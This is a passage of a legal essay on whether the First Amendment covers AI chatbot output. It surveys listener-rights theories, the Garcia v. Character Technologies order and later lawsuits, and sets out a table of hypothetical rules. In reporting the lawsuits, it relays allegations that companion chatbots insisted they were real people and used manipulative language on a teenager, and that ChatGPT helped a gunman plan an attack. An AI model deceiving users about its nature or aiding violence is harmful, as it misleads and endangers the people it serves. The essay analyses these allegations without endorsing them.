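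Sunstein objects that the Court was lenient toward the government in *Mandel* because the case concerned immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court blocked the deportation of a union organiser accused of communist ties. That was also an immigration case, but the organiser lived in the United States and so had speech rights. Salib concludes that the speaker's rights explain the different results. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the government has more power over who enters the country than over people already living there. Salib also acknowledges in a footnote that the Court decided *Bridges* by interpreting a statute.

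His other main example is *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which the Court upheld California's ban on journalists interviewing prisoners of their choice face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and the state had a substantial reason for the ban because press attention was turning some inmates into prison celebrities and causing disciplinary problems. But journalists could still write to prisoners, so the ban closed off one way of hearing them without suppressing what they had to say. A ban on chatbots discussing a ballot measure, by contrast, targets the ideas themselves.

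In that respect the ban is closer to *Lamont*, where the listener won although the sender was foreign. Salib reads that case as mainly about privacy, because returning the card would expose a dissident to the government. The Court did worry about that exposure, but Brennan's opinion relied directly on the right to receive. The cases therefore give more support to Salib's claim that listeners have some protection than to his claim that this protection is always weak.

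Salib's second model treats AI output as a tool for the user's own speech. A student may, for example, ask a chatbot to fix her spelling or suggest outlines for an essay. He also imagines a performance artist who, for a month, says only what a model tells her through a hidden earpiece. Laws that burden such tools would face intermediate scrutiny, which is more demanding than his test for pure listening. Volokh and colleagues think the First Amendment fully protects AI as a tool for speaking, just as it protects the internet.

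### No intent, no speech?

In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) deny that there is any speech for the user to receive. A black armband worn to protest a war is speech because the wearer means something by it, but a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not. They argue that AI output is like the scrap because the model has no intentions and its developers do not intend any particular answer. If the output is not speech, a user has little or no First Amendment right to receive it, just as a walker who finds a rock profound has no right to stop the city from removing it.

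They would still protect what people do with the output. If the voter copies a chatbot's paragraph into a letter to the editor, the letter is her speech. They also accept that restricting a model can stifle speech that people would otherwise use it to produce. They propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny for such laws, because they think the most lenient constitutional test would let the government invent almost any excuse. In practice, their position is much closer to Salib's than the slogan "no speech" suggests.

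Their claim that the model has no intentions depends on how they describe models. They call models "stochastic parrots," a phrase from a 2021 paper for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. They also say that models have no notion of truth, cannot work out what people are thinking and cannot make significant innovations. Much of this relies on older research on systems such as GPT-4, and the claim about innovation is out of date, since models now produce original research. Salib had already rejected the strongest version of the parrot description in 2024, arguing that models form general concepts and apply them to problems absent from their training data.

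Other parts of their argument would still hold if they described how models work more accurately. Developers do not choose each answer, however capable the model is, and the rule that only humans hold speech rights does not depend on how models work.

A model may have something like intent if it works out what a reader misunderstands and chooses words to correct the mistake. Atkinson and colleagues would not necessarily call that intent, because they define intentionality as requiring both sentience and self-awareness. Under their definition, a court might have to decide whether a model is sentient before deciding whether a voter may read what it wrote. Salib avoids this problem by asking what the reader gets from the words.

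If a model met even Atkinson and colleagues' definition of intent, their only remaining reason to deny its output protection would be that it isn't human speech. They are not entirely consistent about whether that reason is enough. At one point they concede that the output of a machine with true intent could be protected, but elsewhere they insist that only human speech qualifies, and that people have no right to receive even a self-aware gorilla's deliberate signs. The lack of a human speaker may be a good reason to deny the gorilla or the model a right of its own, but it is a weaker reason to deny the listener's right, because her interest in understanding the message does not depend on the sender's species. A model with intent would still have no rights under current law, but it would make Salib's comparison with Mandel more exact.

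### Regulation for the listener's sake

Listeners' interests can also justify restricting a chatbot's output, as they do with misleading advertisements. Norton draws a similar lesson from doctors, whom a state may punish for harmful advice or require to disclose certain facts because patients depend on them. She would protect robotic speech that is valuable to listeners while letting the government regulate it to prevent coercion, deception and discrimination.

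The comparisons to professional and commercial speech are weaker than they look. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, although it left room for malpractice law and some factual disclosures. Bartow calls the law of commercial speech a "morass" and doubts that courts would handle AI speech any better. A general power to regulate speech for listeners' benefit would also trouble anyone who distrusts officials to decide what benefits listeners.

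Norton's most specific proposal in 2018 is the more modest one that the government could require a truthful disclosure when a message comes from a robot. People use the source of a message to judge how far to trust it. Norton points to the bots that spread propaganda during the 2016 election. If a thousand accounts praise a candidate, a voter will want to know whether they belong to a thousand people or to one person with a program. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld laws that require political donors and speakers to identify themselves, including in *Citizens United*, even while striking down other limits on campaign speech.

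Disclosure can also harm listeners if it frightens people with important information into silence. Norton accepts an exception for human whistle-blowers who fear retaliation. A label that reads only "automated" is less dangerous to them because it doesn't name the person who runs the program.

### Whose interests count?

Speech usually has several listeners, whose interests differ. Norton gives the example of trolls, who post abuse online partly to amuse other trolls. The abuse is useful to that audience because it hurts the people it targets, so a court cannot measure the value of the speech simply by asking whether listeners like it. This is a serious problem for Collins and Skover's utility view. Norton observes that the people quickest to see value in such speech may be those least likely to suffer from it.

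Grimmelmann offers a rule for these conflicts that he finds throughout First Amendment cases: when willing and unwilling listeners disagree, the willing ones win. The rule suits a private conversation with a chatbot, where the only listener is usually the person who asked. It is less helpful to people outside the conversation, such as someone the chatbot falsely accuses of a crime. It also doesn't help when a listener's short-term wishes conflict with her long-term interests, a possibility Norton also raises. The teenager in *Garcia* wanted to keep talking to a chatbot, and in her lawsuit his mother blames those conversations for his death.

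Citizens also have an interest in what their neighbours hear. *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who bases the right to information partly on each citizen's interest in other voters being well informed, so that they do not support harmful or unjust policies. That interest does not settle whether the government should leave chatbots alone or make them more accurate, because a voter might reasonably want her neighbour's chatbot to be reliable but not trust the state to make it so.

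Another objection is that companies invoke listeners' interests mainly to help themselves. Morgan Weiland, whom Norton quotes, argues that the Supreme Court once treated listeners as stand-ins for a self-governing public but now treats them as individual consumers or voters making choices in a market, and puts their rights below those of corporations. Weiland finds it "deeply ambiguous" whether listeners gain from the resulting deregulation, but says corporate interests always do. Consumers had brought the Virginia pharmacy case, for example, but in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) data companies and drug makers sued, using the First Amendment to defeat a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Cortez and Sage (2023) would respond by tying commercial and corporate speech rights back to natural speakers and listeners.

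However, a company acting in its own interest can also defend a real interest of its customers. *Alexa's Constitutional Rights* (Duncan, 2018) describes a murder investigation in which an Arkansas prosecutor demanded data from Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon resisted, partly on First Amendment grounds, until the suspect handed over the data himself. Amazon was protecting its business, but also customers who did not want the police to hear what they had asked at home.

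Norton would answer Weiland's concern by returning to a doctrine that actually puts listeners first. Courts could ask whether the company wants what its users would want. A voter might well sue to overturn a ban on chatbots explaining a ballot measure, but it is much harder to imagine her suing for the right not to be told that she is talking to a machine.

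## What have courts decided, and what could lawmakers regulate under each theory?

No appellate court has decided whether AI output is speech. The fullest discussion so far is a 2025 order by a federal trial judge in the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character A.I. app, its two founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the app. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

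The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case at the outset, when a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. They argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive. Because this argument relied on listeners' rights, the company did not have to present its chatbots' messages to a teenager as its own. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds this odd because a company that is neither the listener nor the publisher has no obvious First Amendment role.

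### The two findings in *Garcia*

Conway first let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. People usually cannot assert someone else's rights in court, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers' rights are at stake. The Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred sales of weak beer to men under 21 and women under 18. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, since Garcia wanted to restrict what it supplied to its users. She added that the chatbot had no rights of its own, citing a case about Blackie the talking cat.

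Conway then wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as speech. The company had compared talking to its chatbots to talking to video game characters or people on social media. She answered that the company had to show how its chatbots were similar. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas, and the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech."

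Garcia also argued that speech requires an intent to express something. The company replied that courts apply this requirement to conduct, such as displaying an altered flag, not to words. Conway agreed that the test came from cases about conduct, but reasoned that if conduct must be expressive to count as speech, words must be too. She found Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* instructive, and thought the chatbots' output looked more like a language model's decision about what is hateful than like a rule written by people.

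This is the weakest part of the order, because Barrett asked whether a human speaker had made a choice, while the company was asserting the rights of listeners. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* describes the result as permission to assert "a right to receive speech the court would not yet call speech." The two findings are consistent, because a judge can let someone make an argument and then reject it. But a listener-based theory does not require that a human chose the words. Dobson Santiago would ask only whether the output that reached the user carried meaning.

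Conway declined to call the chatbots' output speech on the arguments she had heard, and she could have changed her mind later in the case. Some accounts of the order overstate what she held. Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models "are not speech", and the Tech Justice Law Project, which brought the suit, announced that the First Amendment "does not apply here." The Free Speech Center's account keeps the words "at this stage" but says she found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, when in the order she called that right "purported".

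Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let her other claims proceed. For the product liability claims, she treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. The chatbots' human mannerisms are harder to classify. According to the complaint, they stuttered to seem nervous, used sounds such as "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people, so the alleged design defect consisted partly of words. Dobson Santiago makes the same point by comparison with a lawnmower, which is defective without a blade guard whatever it communicates, whereas a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language is defective because of that language.

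The case ended before anyone could test this distinction. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the suit. The court gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to the same report. Other judges can cite Conway's order but do not have to follow it.

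A Georgia court had meanwhile treated a chatbot's words much as it would a newspaper's. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. Dobson Santiago recounts that the judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters could not prove negligence or actual malice, and he could not recover damages. Actual malice is a First Amendment requirement, so the ruling is consistent with the view that the First Amendment covers AI output, although the judge did not decide that question.

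### Where the later lawsuits stand

The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025. Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the case could depend on whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output. However, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's defence was that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. A court could rule on that causation argument without relying on any theory of speech.

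The First Amendment has come up more directly in litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments as of early December 2026.

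Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* says both Character Technologies and OpenAI claim speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker". This is misleading for at least Character Technologies, because the *Garcia* order shows that the company relied on its users' rights.

More courts will probably face the question soon. In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause another wrongful death suit against OpenAI while similar state cases went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

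Elon Musk's company xAI has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. The California suit challenges a law on disclosing training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Colorado and Minnesota suits bear more directly on AI output. Colorado's law required safeguards against discrimination by automated tools in employment and other decisions. In April 2026 xAI argued that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). This argument is speaker-based because it treats the output as the developer's speech. The complaint also alleges that the law burdens users' speech rights, according to Jenner & Block.

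A magistrate judge soon suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the U.S. Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who asked for the pause because the legislature might replace the law. The order therefore did not decide any question about speech. According to PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit* (2026), Colorado has since passed a version limited to disclosure, due to take effect in January 2027.

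A Minnesota law bars companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. xAI sued in July 2026, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The state's brief had also stressed the delay and called xAI's main injury financial.

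On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put Minnesota's nudification law on hold during xAI's appeal, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It therefore doesn't show whether the judges think the images are speech or, if so, whose.

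### Four rules under four theories

With so few rulings, the practical differences between the theories are easier to see in hypothetical laws. Suppose a state adopts four rules:

- Developers may not supply models that give working instructions for chemical or biological weapons.
- A chatbot must tell its users that it is a machine.
- A company is liable if its chatbot gives a minor harmful personal advice.
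- Chatbots may not criticise public officials.

The table applies four positions to these rules. The first treats the output as the developer's speech. The second is Wu's functionality test, with its exception for censorial motives. The third is Salib's test for output that people want only to hear, which requires the government to have a legitimate reason that is not a pretext. Where people use a model to produce their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny. The fourth relies on listeners' interests both to protect output and to justify regulating it. No court has applied these positions to these rules, so every result in the table is an inference.

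| Rule | Developer's speech | Wu's functionality test | Salib's weaker tests | Listener-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapon-making instructions | Strict scrutiny; a narrow ban probably survives | Probably no coverage; valid | Legitimate reason; valid | Probably strict scrutiny; a narrow ban probably survives |
| Duty to disclose that the speaker is a machine | Lenient review of factual commercial disclosures, stricter review elsewhere; mostly valid | No coverage for tools; probably valid for speech products too | Legitimate reason; valid | Depends on whether the disclosure helps listeners; valid |
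| Liability for harmful personal advice to a minor | Possibly strict scrutiny if liability rests on content; uncertain | No coverage for advice tailored to one person; valid | Legitimate reason; valid | Depends on the minor's reliance and the company's fault; probably valid |
| Ban on criticising officials | Viewpoint discrimination; invalid | Censorial motive triggers coverage; invalid | No legitimate reason; invalid | Viewpoint discrimination against what citizens may hear; invalid |

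Instructions for making weapons rarely fit an existing category of unprotected speech. A chatbot that answers a user's question is not inciting immediate violence, and nobody at the company intends a crime. If the answer is the developer's speech, the state must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny to ban it. It could probably justify banning instructions that would help someone kill thousands of people. A ban on all explanations of explosives would be much harder to defend, because it would cover the contents of chemistry textbooks. The developer might also struggle to claim the instructions as its message if it had trained the model to refuse such requests.

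Under Wu's test, the instructions probably count as information for performing a task, like an aeronautical chart. Although the ban aims to suppress content, Wu's exception for censorial motives probably does not apply, because the ban's purpose is to prevent attacks rather than to silence an opinion. Salib's test leads to the same result more directly. It also avoids the problem he sees in the existing categories, because the state would not have to prove that anybody meant harm.

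A listener-based theory is of limited use to the state in restricting dangerous AI output. Someone who asks an AI how to make nerve gas is a willing listener, and the people the gas might kill are not listeners. To restrict the answer, the state would have to rely on harm to outsiders, as it would if it banned a book.

**Disclosure.** A listener-based theory helps the state most in defending a duty to disclose, for the reasons Norton gave in proposing one. If the output is the developer's speech, the duty compels the developer to speak, but courts are fairly lenient about factual disclosures in commercial settings. The outcome is less certain for fiction. A company that sells an interactive play could object to a rule that made its characters break role every few minutes, though a rule requiring only a notice at the start would be easier to defend.

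*Garcia* offers slight support for rules against deception. Conway let the deceptive practices claim proceed on allegations that chatbots insisted they were real people, but she did not separately test that claim against the First Amendment. Salib's test would probably let a state ban other deceptive output, such as a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist.

**Advice to a minor.** The theories differ most on this rule. If the output is the developer's speech, the listener's age does not settle the matter, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted sales of violent video games to minors. A company could also compare its chatbot to a book that gives dangerous advice. For Wu, though, advice tailored to one child is probably more like a doctor's advice to a patient, which the First Amendment does not cover. That comparison is weaker for a companion chatbot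 playing a character from a novel, because the chatbot's output is closer to fiction than to medical advice.

A listener-based theory would give weight to the child's reliance on the chatbot, but also to other teenagers' interest in asking about sex, drugs or depression. If companies were liable for every bad outcome, they might block those subjects. Dobson Santiago tries to avoid this by leaving claims about design outside the First Amendment and applying the usual rules on falsity and fault when a claim targets content. A parent could then sue over missing age checks without proving that any sentence was unlawful. Courts would still have to decide which kind of claim they had when, as in *Garcia*, the alleged defect consists partly of words.

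**Criticism of officials.** All four positions reject an open ban, but they would treat a disguised one differently. Suppose a state prohibits "unreliable" output about public officials and says it wants to protect voters from errors. If the output is the developer's speech, courts apply strict scrutiny whatever the legislature's motive, because the law singles out a subject. They would do the same if listeners had full protection. Under Wu's or Salib's test, the challenger may have to persuade a judge that the stated reason is false, which is a substantial practical disadvantage because officials seldom admit to censorship.

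### Who decides what views a chatbot expresses?

Opponents of the no-speech position worry about this kind of law. The free speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) in *Garcia* that without First Amendment protection, the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems may provide. It also feared that private plaintiffs would use the unpredictability of lawsuits to make developers remove ideas the plaintiffs disliked. Lyons (2026) likewise concludes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs are protected speech.

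Opponents of speech status reply that denying it does not give the government unlimited power. Wu's exception for censorial motives would still apply, and Atkinson and colleagues would require their weak form of intermediate scrutiny. People would also keep full protection for anything they chose to repeat or publish.

Wu's exception is a good answer to FIRE's claim of limitless power, but a weaker one to its concern about private lawsuits. A businessman who sues because a chatbot called his company corrupt may want to suppress criticism, but the exception depends on the government's motive, and officials might not share his aim. The Supreme Court protected newspapers from the same danger in *Sullivan* by limiting what plaintiffs could win, whatever the state's purpose. If the First Amendment did not cover AI output, developers could not count on that protection.

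Rules against bigoted output are the hardest test for both sides, because some people see them as safety rules and others as censorship. If a chatbot's output is the developer's speech, a law that forbids racist answers discriminates by viewpoint and almost certainly fails. The Supreme Court has refused to accept such a distinction even for fighting words. Under Salib's listener test, preventing harm to the people racist output targets is probably a legitimate reason, so the law might stand. But another state could then forbid output it considered hostile to religion, for the same stated reason. To uphold only the first law, a court would have to explain why the second state's claim of harm was a pretext and the first's was not.

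xAI's complaint against Colorado draws on this fear of imposed views, but the state's original law is not the best example. A program that scores job applicants is a tool on Wu's test, and an employer who rejects women cannot escape discrimination law by calling the rejection letter speech. The complaint would have more force against a state that told a chatbot how to answer a question about affirmative action.
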